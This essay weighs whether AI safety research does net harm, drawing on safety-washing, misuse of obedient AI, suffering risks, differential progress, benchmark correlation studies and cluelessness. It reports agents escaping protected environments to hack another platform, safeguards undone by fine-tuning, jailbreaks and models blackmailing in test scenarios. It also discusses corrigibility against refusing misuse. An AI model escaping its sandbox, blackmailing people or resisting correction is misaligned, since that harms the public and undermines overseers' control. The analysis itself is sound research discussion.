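Research that hides a system's symptoms can lead its developer to underestimate the risk. So can a test that misses many dangerous systems or a safeguard that is easy to defeat. Customers and regulators may also take less care once they hear that the system has passed the test or has the safeguard.

Suppose 30% of new systems are dangerous, and a test catches 40% of the dangerous ones and never fails a safe one. Out of 100 systems, 12 fail and 88 pass, and 18 of those that pass are dangerous. A pass should therefore lower a developer's estimate of the chance that a system is dangerous only from 30% to about 20%. If the developer would have held everything back without the test but treats a pass as proof of safety, it releases 18 dangerous systems because of the test. If it would have released everything anyway but now holds back the systems that fail, it releases 12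 fewer dangerous ones.

A safeguard can also be weaker than it looks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that a tiny amount of further training can undo the good behaviour that developers have trained into a model. They also suspect that the way AI companies talk about alignment could mislead people, because companies often describe it as serving humanity in general but use techniques that can fit a model to anybody's preferences. This is a form of *safety-washing*, in which a company uses the language or appearance of safety to look more responsible than it is. A company can do the same by citing a high score on a safety benchmark that mostly measures capabilities.

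Recent court documents describe safeguards at OpenAI that failed. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued five AI companies in California. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), alleges that in July hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their "supposedly protected environments", reached the open internet and hacked into another organisation's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. OpenAI also had an internal board to review new models before release. Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (2026) reports testimony by Mira Murati, the company's former technology chief, that Altman had wrongly told her its lawyers had cleared a model to bypass this board.

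Either case counts against safety research only if OpenAI would have been more careful without the safeguard. A company with no protected environment might not have run hundreds of agents at once, but it might equally have run them with no barrier at all. The harm in the example above also depends on the developer misunderstanding the test, and finding out how many dangerous systems a test misses is itself safety research. So the worry is a good reason to report a method's weaknesses along with its successes, but not to stop looking for better methods.

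### Obedient AI in the wrong hands

Suppose the safeguards do work, and an AI system reliably does what the people in charge of it want. Then those people's aims matter a great deal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider an AGI that is better than people at virtually all intellectual work, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

- M1. If such a system is misaligned, it may take power from humanity, because power is useful for almost any aim.
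- M2. If it is aligned with the people who control it, they may use it to seize power or kill on a large scale.
- M3. Many of the techniques that make the first catastrophe less likely make the second more likely.
- Conclusion: much alignment research reduces one catastrophic risk by increasing another.

The philosopher Simon Friederich argued that M3 follows from the meaning of alignment, since a completely aligned AI does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reject this argument. An AI could in principle be aligned with everyone whose interests count morally, so its controllers could not use it to exploit any of them. It could also be aligned well enough not to seize power but not well enough to carry out a long plan for a dictator. They instead defend M3 by examining existing techniques. Training on feedback from people or another AI can instil almost any behaviour,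 and so can directly altering a model's internal representations. The developers of constitutional AI, one such technique, acknowledged that it also makes harmful systems easier to train.

How easily someone can misuse a model depends on their access to it. Anyone who can chat with the model can look for a prompt that gets past its safeguards. A customer allowed to retrain the model can train those safeguards away. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can do almost anything with it. That includes the developer's staff, thieves, and a government that takes over the company.

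Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative. Evidence about catastrophic misuse was mixed when they wrote. Two studies had found that giving people a language model in addition to the internet did not significantly improve their plans for a biological attack, but newer tests by AI companies suggested that models were becoming useful for such work.

Training an AI to refuse misuse can conflict with keeping it *corrigible*, which means that people can correct it and change its aims. A superhuman system that really has the goal of resisting misuse should usually succeed, but many safety researchers also want AI systems to be corrigible. A system that lets its developers fix a mistake in its aims will also let whoever controls it give it worse ones. If it resisted everyone, it would be safe from dictators, but nobody could correct its developers' mistakes. Developers could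 try to build a system that accepts correction only from the right people, but those people would have to remain trustworthy and nobody else could be allowed to gain control of their access.

Even if M3 is true, alignment research can reduce the total risk. Let *p* be the chance that people can control the system, *t* the chance of catastrophe if they can't, and *m* the chance of catastrophe if they can. The total risk is (1 − *p*)*t* + *pm*. If *t* is 50% and *m* is 10%, research that raises *p* from 60% to 80% increases the risk from misuse from 6% to 8% but cuts the risk from loss of control from 20% to 10%, so the total falls from 26% to 18%. Raising *p* lowers the total whenever *t* is larger than *m*, as long as the two catastrophes are equally bad and the research doesn't change *t* or *m*. Someone who thinks a permanent human dictatorship would be worse than an AI takeover will weigh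 the two risks differently. And a technique that only partly works could give people enough control for a single devastating attack but not enough to prevent a takeover.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still support technical work on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned and on robustness, which makes a model's good behaviour harder to undo without giving anyone a new way to redirect it. But they favour governance most. Slowing a race between companies, requiring outside risk assessments and making companies liable for harm should all reduce misuse without making a takeover more likely. Customers already pay for obedient models, so researchers probably add most by working on protections that customers won't pay for.

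People could also do great harm with obedient AI without any malice. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that aligning powerful AI with society's current values could lock in its moral blind spots. If people today care too little about some kinds of suffering, an AI that faithfully does what they want will also give that suffering too little weight.

### Near misses

Brian Tomasik, who writes about preventing extreme suffering, argues in an essay on his website Reducing Suffering that almost aligning an AI may be worse than failing completely. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would destroy everything people value, but it would have no reason to create minds that can suffer. An AI that has learned most of what people value would value minds too, and might create enormous numbers of them. If it has one important detail wrong, they could all be miserable.

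Tomasik gives two deliberately simple examples. In the first, an AI has a perfect description of human values, but an error reverses the sign, so it tries to make the world as bad as possible by those values. In the second, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy minds, but its definition of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates minds with severe depression or schizophrenia. An error like the first happened at OpenAI in 2019, when a programming mistake reversed the reward while GPT-2 was training on human ratings, and the model learned to write the kind of text that the raters liked least.

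A calculation explains why Tomasik takes even a tiny chance of this seriously. If the greatest possible amount of suffering is 1, and the future would otherwise contain a millionth of that, an AI that tries to minimise suffering can prevent at most 0.000001. If its goal has a probability *p* of being reversed, the expected suffering is at least *p*. So for someone who cares only about suffering, giving the AI this goal does more harm than good if *p* is greater than one in a million.

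The answer changes if happiness counts as well. If the best possible future scores +1, the reversed one −1 and the paperclip future 0, an attempt at alignment that otherwise succeeds has an expected value of (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is the probability of reversal. That is positive when *p* is below one half. The argument against alignment therefore depends heavily on the view that preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness.

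It also assumes that an indifferent AI would cause little suffering, which Tomasik himself doubts. An AI that only wanted to make paperclips might simulate suffering creatures because it was useful, and would have no reason to spare them. A nearly aligned AI might at least have learned that torture is bad, or might misunderstand consciousness and create far fewer conscious minds. He says he doesn't know enough to have a firm opinion.

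Finally, the argument depends on how good alignment techniques already are. With no alignment research there would be almost no risk of a near miss, because nobody would be aiming AI at human values, and with perfect research there would be none. The risk peaks somewhere in between, so more research raises it before that point and lowers it afterwards.

A researcher who posts as steve2152 thinks we are already past the point where better alignment increases s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale). In the discussion under *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks* (MichaelStJules, 2021), he compared alignment to darts. The bullseye is a good future, some other parts of the board are terrible, and missing the board scores zero. Better aim could be harmful if players would otherwise miss the board. But every developer wants an AI that does roughly what people ask,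 and steve2152 expects the obvious techniques to get that far, and so hit the board, without help from safety researchers. After that, better aim moves the dart towards the bullseye. He admitted that his expectation depended on the kind of AI he had in mind.

MichaelStJules was not persuaded, arguing that the closer an AI comes to human values, the more minds it may want to create, so more could go wrong. Neither of them offered a way to measure where the peak lies. But today's language models do mostly attempt what their users ask, which fits steve2152's prediction about the board.

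Researchers can work on preventing near misses without settling this first, for example by designing AI systems so that a small error can't turn a good goal into its opposite. *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) argues that such work is promising because avoiding some bad outcomes is easier than achieving one very specific good outcome. This work should also appeal to people who value happiness, since they have even more to lose from a reversed goal.

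### Drawing people away from better work

A project whose own effects are all good can still leave the world worse off if the people doing it would otherwise have done something better. A promising result attracts funding, the funding attracts students, and another line of research loses the people it needed. This worry was one reason Karnofsky's odds were cautious.

The size of the loss depends on what the project's staff would otherwise have done. Suppose each researcher produces 3 units of value on a new project and would have produced 5 on the best alternative in safety research. If a fraction *f* of the staff would have worked on that alternative, and the rest would have done nothing that affects AI risk, the net gain is 3 − 5*f* units per person, so the project does harm if *f* is above 60%. If the rest would otherwise have sped up AI development, the project can do good even with *f*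 above 60%.

MichaelStJules pointed out that publishing an idea that matters mostly to people with other priorities may also take attention away from your own, though it may win their cooperation. The same problem could arise on a larger scale if Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are right to prefer governance. A government that paid for alignment research out of its budget for regulating AI companies could then increase the danger, even if the research went well.

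Displacement is hard to demonstrate, because nobody can observe the research that didn't happen. It is also a weaker objection to safety research as a whole than the other harms, because it presupposes that some safety research is worth doing. It matters most when projects compete for a few experienced people. A physicist who moves into interpretability from outside AI takes nobody away from another safety project, but the senior researcher who supervises her might otherwise have led one.

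## Predicting whether a particular project will help

The harm that safety research can do varies greatly from project to project. A method that makes AI agents follow long instructions is worth a lot of money to the companies that sell those agents, while a proof that some training method must eventually fail is probably worth nothing to them. Someone choosing what to work on only needs to judge one project against whatever they would do instead, not the whole field.

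People usually approach this question through *differential progress*, which means advancing protective knowledge more than dangerous capabilities. Nick Bostrom proposed a version of the idea in 2002. He thought people probably could not stop a technology with large commercial potential from being developed, but could still influence which technologies arrived first.

### Months gained and months lost

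Suppose the deadline is 60 months away, and safety researchers together make one month's worth of progress each month. Without a certain project, they will have made 60 months' worth by the deadline. If the project adds *s* months' worth of progress but brings the deadline forward by *t* months, the total becomes 60 − *t* + *s*, which is more than 60 if *s* is larger than *t*. The 60 cancels out, so anyone can apply this test without knowing when the deadline is, provided the project finishes before it.

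Suppose a team finds a better way to detect whether a model is hiding its aims, and other safety researchers would have needed three months to find it. Companies benefit only slightly, so the deadline comes just a week sooner. The net gain is about two and three-quarter months.

Suppose a team makes AI agents more reliable at long tasks. Safety researchers gain a month of progress by handing more of their own work to these agents. But the agents are also much easier to sell, and the extra investment brings the deadline forward by two months, for a net loss of one month.

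A project's net effect is *s* − *t*, and the ratio of *s* to *t* can be misleading. A project that gains six months and loses two is worth far more than one that gains a week and loses nothing, although the second has a better ratio. Researchers who refuse to accept any capability side effects may end up doing harmless work that helps little.

Paul Christiano gives a reason to expect *s* to be larger in most cases. He would be a small part of the effort to speed up AI even if he worked on it full-time, but he is a much larger part of the effort to make AI safe. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people work on safety and 50,000 on capabilities, and that each field's progress is proportional to its size. A year of one person's work would then advance safety by about nine hours, or capabilities by about ten minutes. A safety researcher whose work also advanced capabilities as much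 as a full-time capabilities researcher's would still advance safety by 50 times as much time as capabilities.

Someone replied to Christiano that people who worry about AI believe they understand something about its future that most of the field has missed. If they are right, they may also speed up AI by much more than one would expect from so few people. A small team developed RLHF, and Oliver Habryka's estimates imply that it brought transformative AI closer by at least four to eight weeks. By the months test, it did good only if it advanced safety research by more than one or two months. If Christiano's guess of a few days is right, a week of safety progress would have been enough.

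### What the test leaves out

The test counts all months equally, but if the field is growing, the months lost at the end are the most productive ones. If safety researchers will be making progress three times as fast by the deadline as they do today, a project has to gain more than three months of progress at today's pace for every month it brings the deadline forward. But a technique that improves today's AI systems by a year's worth of progress may bring the deadline forward by much less than a year, because it doesn't speed up the building of chip factories and power stations.

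Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for theoretical work on alignment, has a more basic objection. In *a note about differential technological development*, he rejects the argument that research is good on balance because it advances alignment more than capabilities. He imagines that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that many people can work on at once. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help, because the steps within each piece must be done in order. If AGI is 26 years away, research that brings it forward by two years is fatal, even if it completes all 900 person-years of divisible work, because it leaves too little time to finish the 25-year pieces.

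That research would pass the months test by a wide margin, since it finishes nine-tenths of the work while losing two years. The test can be fixed by counting only progress on whatever is holding up a solution, which gives the research an *s* of zero. Soares thinks the slow part is theory, because researchers may need a generation to replace their first, subtly wrong concepts. Studying the behaviour of existing systems goes faster with more people.

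One reader pointed out that people may not know which work is the slow part until they have done some of the rest. Another asked whether building AGI also has slow parts. If it does, research that advances only the fast parts of capabilities doesn't bring the deadline forward either. Soares's argument is strongest if AGI needs no more deep ideas and alignment needs several. If practical alignment methods that improve along with the systems are good enough, his example doesn't apply.

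The test also leaves out harms other than using up time, such as persuading a developer to release a system it would have withheld. It is most useful for rejecting projects. If *t* is larger than *s* even on generous assumptions, the project needs some other justification.

### Safety scores and general capability

Researchers can't observe *s* or *t*, but they can check whether more capable models also score better on safety tests. Ren, Basart and colleagues did this for dozens of models in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined each model's scores on 12 benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into a single capabilities score. They gave the most weight to the benchmarks that best separated strong models from weak ones. This score, the first principal component, accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores among models trained to chat.

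Finally, they compared how the models ranked on capability with how they ranked on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, −100% means that one is the reverse of the other, and 0% means that there is no relationship. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark with a figure that high is hard to tell apart from a capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. Higher scores always mean safer behaviour in these results:

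| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising AI | QuALITY | 89% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving good answers in conversation | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
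| Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back to them | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks rose with capability, so a developer could use them for safety-washing just by training a larger model. This correlation can depend heavily on how researchers measure a property. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, because it also improves when a model gets more answers right. A measure without this effect had a correlation of only 20.1%.

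The accompanying post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, advises safety researchers to concentrate on problems that scaling up models won't solve. This is good advice about counterfactual effects. If a property improves whenever developers scale up, safety work on it mostly brings forward an improvement that was already coming, so *s* is small.

The correlations compare different models, so they don't measure *t*. Whether a project helps or harms depends on what its technique does to the model it is applied to. Suppose one team raises its TruthfulQA score by training a bigger model, and another by teaching the same model not to repeat a list of popular myths. The benchmark's correlation with capability is 81% in both cases, but only the first team has made AI much more capable. Testing a model before and after applying a technique would be better evidence, but even that can miss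 commercial value. For example, RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores on several standard tests while making it far more useful to customers.

A correlation can also have a cause other than capability. A commenter on the post pointed out that newer models are more capable and have also had more safety work done on them. The commenter expected the figures for weapons knowledge to turn positive if developers started removing that knowledge from their best models. A member of the team agreed that the correlations are not causal and need not persist. The team hopes to change them by finding training methods that make safety improve with capability. If it succeeds, a high correlation would be a sign that researchers had solved a problem.

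Later studies confirm that some kinds of safety don't improve as models become more capable. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty, meaning whether a model says what it believes, from accuracy. Across 27 models, training computation correlated 87% with accuracy and −60% with honesty. This supports the suspicion that TruthfulQA had mostly been measuring knowledge. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests 15 models on human rights scenarios, GPT-6.1-sol was the most capable by a clear margin but scored barely better on avoiding harm than the much less capable Kimi-K2.6.

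*PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 10% between capability and a model's reluctance to use dangerous abilities. It measured capability by a rating based on which chatbot's answers people prefer. Ren and colleagues had counted an earlier version of the same rating as an alignment benchmark, and found that it rose with capability. So whether safety and capability appear to be correlated depends partly on whether researchers count user preference as a measure of safety or of capability.

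The results also depend on which models researchers test. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four benchmarks for AI agents. Across seven models, recognising harmless behaviour as harmless appeared to trade off against refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −64%. Across 18 models, the correlation was 2%. A quarter of random sets of seven models produced a correlation of at least 50%, positive or negative.

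Wang and colleagues also gave models fictional scenarios in which they could blackmail someone or leak information. More capable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −44% across 21 models. But the correlation shrank to −16% across 40 models, and averaged close to zero among models from the same organisation. This suggests differences between developers explain much of the original result. A small study like this is therefore a poor basis for choosing or abandoning a research area.

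### Features that make harm less likely

Without good measurements, people predict whether a project will help from its features. The most useful sign is probably a lack of commercial value, which keeps *t* small and gives companies little reason to do the work themselves.

Choosing work that nobody else would do doesn't always make a project more likely to do more good than harm. If someone else would have done the whole project anyway, its benefits and harms shrink together. The balance improves when others would have produced only the harmful part. Suppose a study of how models store information suggests both a way to make them faster and a way to detect hidden aims. If engineers were about to find the faster design anyway, and nobody else was looking for hidden aims, the study brings the faster design forward by almost no time and keeps its full benefit.

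Soares thinks mainstream research is less likely than unusual research to shorten the time to AGI by much, because someone else would often have the same idea within months or a few years. He thinks unusual research probably won't shorten it at all, but could shorten it a lot if it does. He advises both kinds of researcher to be careful about what they publish.

A project that would do harm if its team published everything can help if the team is able to withhold dangerous results. Suppose a project will gain two months of safety progress but has a 20% chance of also revealing an insight that brings the deadline forward by 15 months. A team that always publishes can expect to gain 2 months and lose 0.2 × 15 = 3, so the project does harm. If the team withholds everything whenever it finds the dangerous insight, it can expect to gain 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 months and lose nothing. Soares supports some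 theoretical research on roughly this condition. But the team has to recognise that the insight is dangerous and keep it secret, and Soares himself thinks the world has a terrible record on cybersecurity.

Finally, some projects do no damage when they fail. If a mathematician can't prove a theorem about safe systems, nobody relies on the theorem. But a monitoring tool that fails unnoticed falsely reassures the company that depends on it.

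### Robustly positive work

In the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought that solving some technical problems would be harmful because it would speed up machine intelligence more than the means of controlling it. To limit the risk, he preferred projects that would do good across a wide range of scenarios, by means acceptable on a wide range of moral views. He thought that analysis of the strategic situation qualified, particularly the search for considerations that would reverse people's priorities. So did building up a group of capable, altruistic people and donors who could act on the findings. He also favoured technical work on safety, with care over information that could speed up AI.

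A participant in *Superintelligence 29*, an online reading group on the chapter, objected that this looks like ambiguity aversion, a dislike of uncertain odds that can lead people to turn down good bets. Suppose a risky project has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 8 units of harm. Its expected value is 2.8 units of good, more than a safe project that always does 2.

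The participant also suggested a defence that Bostrom hadn't made. People tend to overestimate the benefits of their own projects and underestimate the harms. If the risky project's real chance of success is 50%, its expected value is only 1, and the safe project is better. On this view, a preference for robust work corrects for this optimism, and is more justified when people are less able to check their estimates.

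Work that is robust in Bostrom's sense is hard to find, and even the work he chose may not qualify. The book's early readers included two future founders of OpenAI, so even persuading people to take the danger seriously may have brought the deadline closer. Bostrom did stress recruiting people who cared about finding the truth, but he couldn't control who read the book.

### Useless or harmful

Christiano thinks that people who worry about doing harm tend to neglect the likelier outcome that their work makes no difference. When someone asked him to imagine that his research had turned out to be bad for the world and to explain how, he said he might have crowded out better researchers, convinced people of things that were false, made them less worried about alignment, or given irresponsible projects a respectable excuse. His techniques might also have hastened dangerous AI.

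But he thought that for people making a serious effort to do good, the chance that their work won't matter is typically far more important than the chance that it will do harm. Large changes to the world usually take a lot of effort, so people seldom make them by accident. He didn't extend this to efforts to gain political power or undermine other people's plans, and he sympathised with extreme caution in fields such as biosecurity. He thought the harms people can foresee are usually small compared with the benefits they are aiming for. But because actions also have unpredictable effects, he guessed that half of all well-intentioned actions make the world worse in the end.

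The questioner replied that AI research itself looks like something a well-meaning person would do, yet may be very bad for the world. That is a reason to look harder for possible harms in this field than in most others, and Christiano agreed that it deserves particular attention.

However, a project can contribute nothing to safety and still do harm by speeding up AI. If its safety work has a probability *u* of being useless, the project helps only if (1 − *u*) × *s* is larger than *t*, where *s* is the time it would gain for safety if it worked and *t* is the time by which it speeds up AI whether or not it works. If *s* is three months and *t* is a week, the project is worth doing as long as *u* is below about 92%. If *t* is a month, the limit falls to about 67%. Christiano's claim is therefore most reassuring about projects with small side effects. Someone who thinks most alignment research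 is useless should worry more about the side effects of all of it.

### Byrnes and St. Jules

Steven Byrnes, the safety researcher who posts as steve2152, defended judging projects one at a time in his 2021 exchange with Michael St. Jules. St. Jules had argued that people who can't test whether they are making AI safer will fall back on arbitrary judgements and wishful thinking. Byrnes asked him to imagine two equally skilled teams with an hour to prepare for an unfamiliar board game. One studies the rules and plans its moves, while the other throws away the rulebook and watches television. The first team has no feedback and some of its plans may backfire, but Byrnes would still bet on that team.

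The comparison is a good argument for thinking ahead, but it leaves out side effects, since a team's planning doesn't make the game harder. St. Jules granted that unpublished research is mostly harmless, apart from the time it takes. He denied that this makes it good in expectation, and he worried more about what happens after publication.

Byrnes answered that some publications help on some plausible views and do harm on none, and that researchers should publish these. His example was an analysis of what would happen if a cosmic ray flipped one bit in an AI's memory and reversed its goal. Other publications help on some views and do harm on others, and for these he recommended looking for changes that would remove the risk and keep the benefit. Byrnes thought most current technical work wasn't harmful on any plausible view. St. Jules thought almost all of it was harmful on at least one,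 and agreed that this was the crux of their disagreement.

They differed partly because they set different standards. St. Jules asked whether a reasonable person could disagree that a project was good, and he assumed that one could until somebody had worked through the trade-offs in detail. For example, work that prevents extinction may also make a future full of suffering more likely. He thought his uncertainty about the size of such risks was too great for any single set of probabilities to represent. He also looked at combinations of projects whose risks might offset one another.

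Byrnes thought this standard would stop people from doing anything. A firefighter doesn't refuse to spray a burning wall just because something unexpected might happen when it gets wet. Byrnes would try hard to think of harms, but he would abandon a project with a clear and specific benefit only if he found a comparably clear and specific harm. St. Jules replied that the harms he had in mind were specific, but conceded that long chains of consequences are fragile and might therefore deserve less weight.

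St. Jules also quoted Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy. Whenever Muehlhauser investigated an AI-related project, he concluded that it was "nearly as likely to be net-negative as net-positive", and he ended up mostly funding the growth of knowledge and talent. Byrnes replied that Muehlhauser worked mainly on governance, where Byrnes would expect more projects to have serious downsides than in technical research.

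A project doesn't qualify for Byrnes's best category if it is harmful on even one plausible view, and with enough views to consider, almost any publication will be. St. Jules could therefore be right about how few projects qualify. But a project can have a positive expected value without being harmless on every view, so Byrnes could still be right to go ahead with many of the others. St. Jules thought that building a model and varying its assumptions might settle some cases. That can work for harms somebody has identified, but a model can't include consequences nobody has thought of.

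## The argument that nobody can know the overall effect

Most of a research project's consequences are more distant than its foreseeable side effects, and nobody has described them. Philosophers worried about distant consequences long before anyone worked on AI safety, and the argument that nobody can know whether safety research helps or harms overall grew out of that worry. They use the term *cluelessness* for having no justified view on whether an action's total consequences are better than those of an alternative.

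### A rescue in Passau

Johann Kühberger, the director of music at Passau cathedral, told his successor that he had once saved another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) uses the story to introduce a problem that the philosopher James Lenman raised in 2000. Any bystander would have called the rescue a good deed, but if the story is true, it led to millions of deaths, and so did everything that made the rescue possible, including Kühberger's parents conceiving him when they did.

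Lenman argued against consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. According to Chappell's *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, he reasoned that people have no idea what their actions will lead to in the long run, so they have no idea what consequentialism recommends, and that a moral theory that can't guide people is inadequate. Chappell thinks each of these premises is probably false, and adds that distant consequences would still matter even if people couldn't track them. That may save consequentialism as an account of what matters, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to take up a safety project.

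In *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves (2016) explains why the remote consequences of an action don't die away. J. J. C. Smart, who defended consequentialism, thought they did, like ripples on a pond, and that people could therefore usually ignore them. If you stop to help an old woman across the road, you both do everything a few seconds later for the rest of that day, and so do some of the people you meet. A few of those people will conceive a child that evening, and a delay of seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so they have a different child, who lives a different life and has different descendants. The number of people affected grows with each generation.

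The remote effects are unlikely to cancel out either. If each one independently has an even chance of adding or subtracting one unit of good, the total will on average be about 80 units from zero after ten thousand effects and about 800 after a million. (Karnofsky's thousand projects would probably do good overall only because each was slightly more likely to do good than harm.) So Greaves accepts that nobody can be much more than 50% sure that helping the woman will turn out for the best.

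### Simple and complex cases

Greaves argues that this shouldn't affect the decision. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past her does. If you give the two stories equal probability, they cancel out when you compare expected values, and the woman's safe crossing is reason enough to help her. Greaves calls this kind of uncertainty "simple cluelessness".

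Lenman had objected that this relies on the principle of indifference, under which possibilities count as equally likely when there is no more reason to believe one than another. The unrestricted principle contradicts itself. If you know only that someone is about to take a book from a shelf, you could say there is a 50% chance that it is red, because it is either red or not. You could also say the chance is 10%, because there are ten colours it might be. Greaves concedes that nobody has worked out exactly when the principle applies, but argues that it must sometimes apply. Statisticians use a version of it to interpret medical trials, so anyone who rejected it entirely would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice. Burch-Brown's *Clues for consequentialists* (2014) also finds Lenman too pessimistic, arguing that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others.

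But some choices lack this symmetry. Greaves calls cluelessness *complex* when three conditions hold:

- there are reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one action will tend to be substantially better than those of the other
- there are also reasons to think the opposite
- it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other

Her example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. Evaluators rank it highly because of the number of young children it saves. Each child who survives also adds a person to the population for perhaps 60 years, and may later have children. Lower child mortality also changes how many children other families choose to have. Together, these effects may matter more than the lives the evaluators counted. There are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Unlike the two stories about the dictator,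 these arguments aren't symmetrical, so the principle of indifference gives no reason to weight them equally.

Safety research fits the three conditions well. It may prevent an AI takeover, but it may also bring dangerous systems sooner, reassure people who ought to be worried, or give a dictator an obedient AI. Nobody thinks that not doing the research would cause the same harms in the same way, so the two options are not symmetrical.

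Greaves was tentative about how much follows from this. The three conditions also hold when someone chooses a degree course, considers having children or thinks about giving up caffeine, and most people make such choices without feeling paralysed. Perhaps people who worry about cluelessness when giving to charity are making the same mistake as someone who can't choose a degree. Or perhaps her conditions miss what is troubling about the charitable case. Yim's *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues instead that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

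### A set of probabilities instead of one

On one description, a person faces complex cluelessness when their evidence is too poor to support any particular probability. Mogensen follows Greaves in representing that person's beliefs by a set of probability functions, each of which is a complete assignment of probabilities. Each function gives its own expected value for an action, so the person can no longer decide simply by choosing the action with the highest expected value.

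Mogensen replaces it with the *maximality rule*, under which a person should prefer one action to another only if every function in the set gives the first a higher expected value. If the functions rank the two actions differently, the person need not prefer either, and each is permissible unless some other option has a higher expected value under every function.

He applies the rule to two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a seriously ill child. By a 2018 estimate, the Against Malaria Foundation could do as much good as saving a young child's life for between $757 and $3,197. The comparison looks easy only if the far future is ignored. Nick Bostrom calculates that cutting the risk of human extinction by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. At that rate, a change of one in ten quadrillion is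 worth one life. The malaria charity's bed nets affect population, the environment and the pace of invention, and presumably change the risk of extinction by some tiny amount, but nobody knows in which direction. If the nets come out sufficiently harmful under even one function in the set, an impartial donor need not prefer them to the wishes. The donor need not prefer the wishes either.

Mogensen doubts that work aimed directly at the far future escapes this problem, and mentions work on risks from AI as an example. Nobody has good evidence that such work achieves its ultimate aims, or will have it soon, because the results would take centuries to observe. People have to rely on the kind of intuitions that have done badly wherever anyone could check them.

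Mogensen acknowledges that the maximality rule has an awkward consequence. Suppose the chance of rain might be anything from 20% to 80%. One bet pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and a second pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. Each bet loses money on average at some probabilities in that range, so the rule lets you turn down both, even though taking both would earn $5 whatever the weather. Mogensen thinks the rival rules have worse problems, and claims only that maximality is plausible enough that nobody can rule it out.

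He also admits that he can't prove the set must be wide enough to include functions that disagree about the two charities. No one has a satisfactory theory of how wide a set the evidence requires, so he relies on an intuition that he takes to be widely shared. He is inclined to believe that effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, are right about which causes deserve priority, but he lacks a decision theory that supports those priorities without playing down the uncertainty.

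### Uncertain and unaware

Anthony DiGiovanni's 2025 sequence of essays tries to give an argument where Mogensen relied on intuition. Its main idea is unawareness, which is easiest to distinguish from uncertainty with a simple example.

The gardener who gives frost a 30% chance is uncertain, but she knows what frost would do to her tomatoes and can put a value on it. She may have only a vague idea that frost covers might attract pests, without knowing which pests or how much they would eat. DiGiovanni calls this coarse awareness. The covers may also carry a fungus that has never occurred to her, so she can't weigh it against the frost.

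This matters little for one bed of tomatoes, because she understands roughly how covers work and gardeners have used them successfully for years. DiGiovanni thinks that people can generally trust their judgement when they understand the mechanisms involved or have a record of success in similar cases, so nobody needs to worry that a sandwich will kill them for some reason they have never imagined. He gives the same answer to Greaves's everyday cases. A comparison fails only when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details, and he thinks most everyday decisions don't.

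He thinks improving the whole future is different. Nobody has watched a civilisation develop after the arrival of AI far more capable than people, and nobody has a record of steering one. The future is long, and even the next decade may be hard to foresee. If AI could change the world as much in ten years as ordinary progress would in a century, people today may understand the coming decade about as well as people in 1900 understood the 20th century.

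Premise U1 of the argument from unknown sign requires grounds for expecting an action's total consequences to be better. For DiGiovanni, it is enough to have a reason to expect that an idealised version of yourself, able to add up every consequence, would favour the action. You don't have to calculate the consequences yourself. But a rule of thumb such as "prevent obvious disasters" doesn't provide this reason by itself. You also need a reason to think that actions that follow the rule have better total consequences, including the consequences you haven't thought of.

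### Intervals and incomparability

DiGiovanni then adapts expected value to unawareness. In outline, the procedure is:

1. List the possibilities you have thought of, such as "misaligned AI takes over", and add a catch-all for everything you haven't.
2. Break each possibility into more specific versions, and give each version a value.
3. Find the ways of assigning probabilities to these versions that you have no good reason to choose between, and keep all of them.
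4. Work out the action's expected value under each assignment.

The result is an interval instead of a single number. Suppose a project's expected value runs from −5 to 8. DiGiovanni claims that the evidence doesn't determine a single figure, so there is no true value within that range for more thought to reveal. The project is better than a certain loss of 6 and worse than a certain gain of 9, but it is *incomparable* with a certain gain of 2, which means it is neither better, nor worse, nor equally good.

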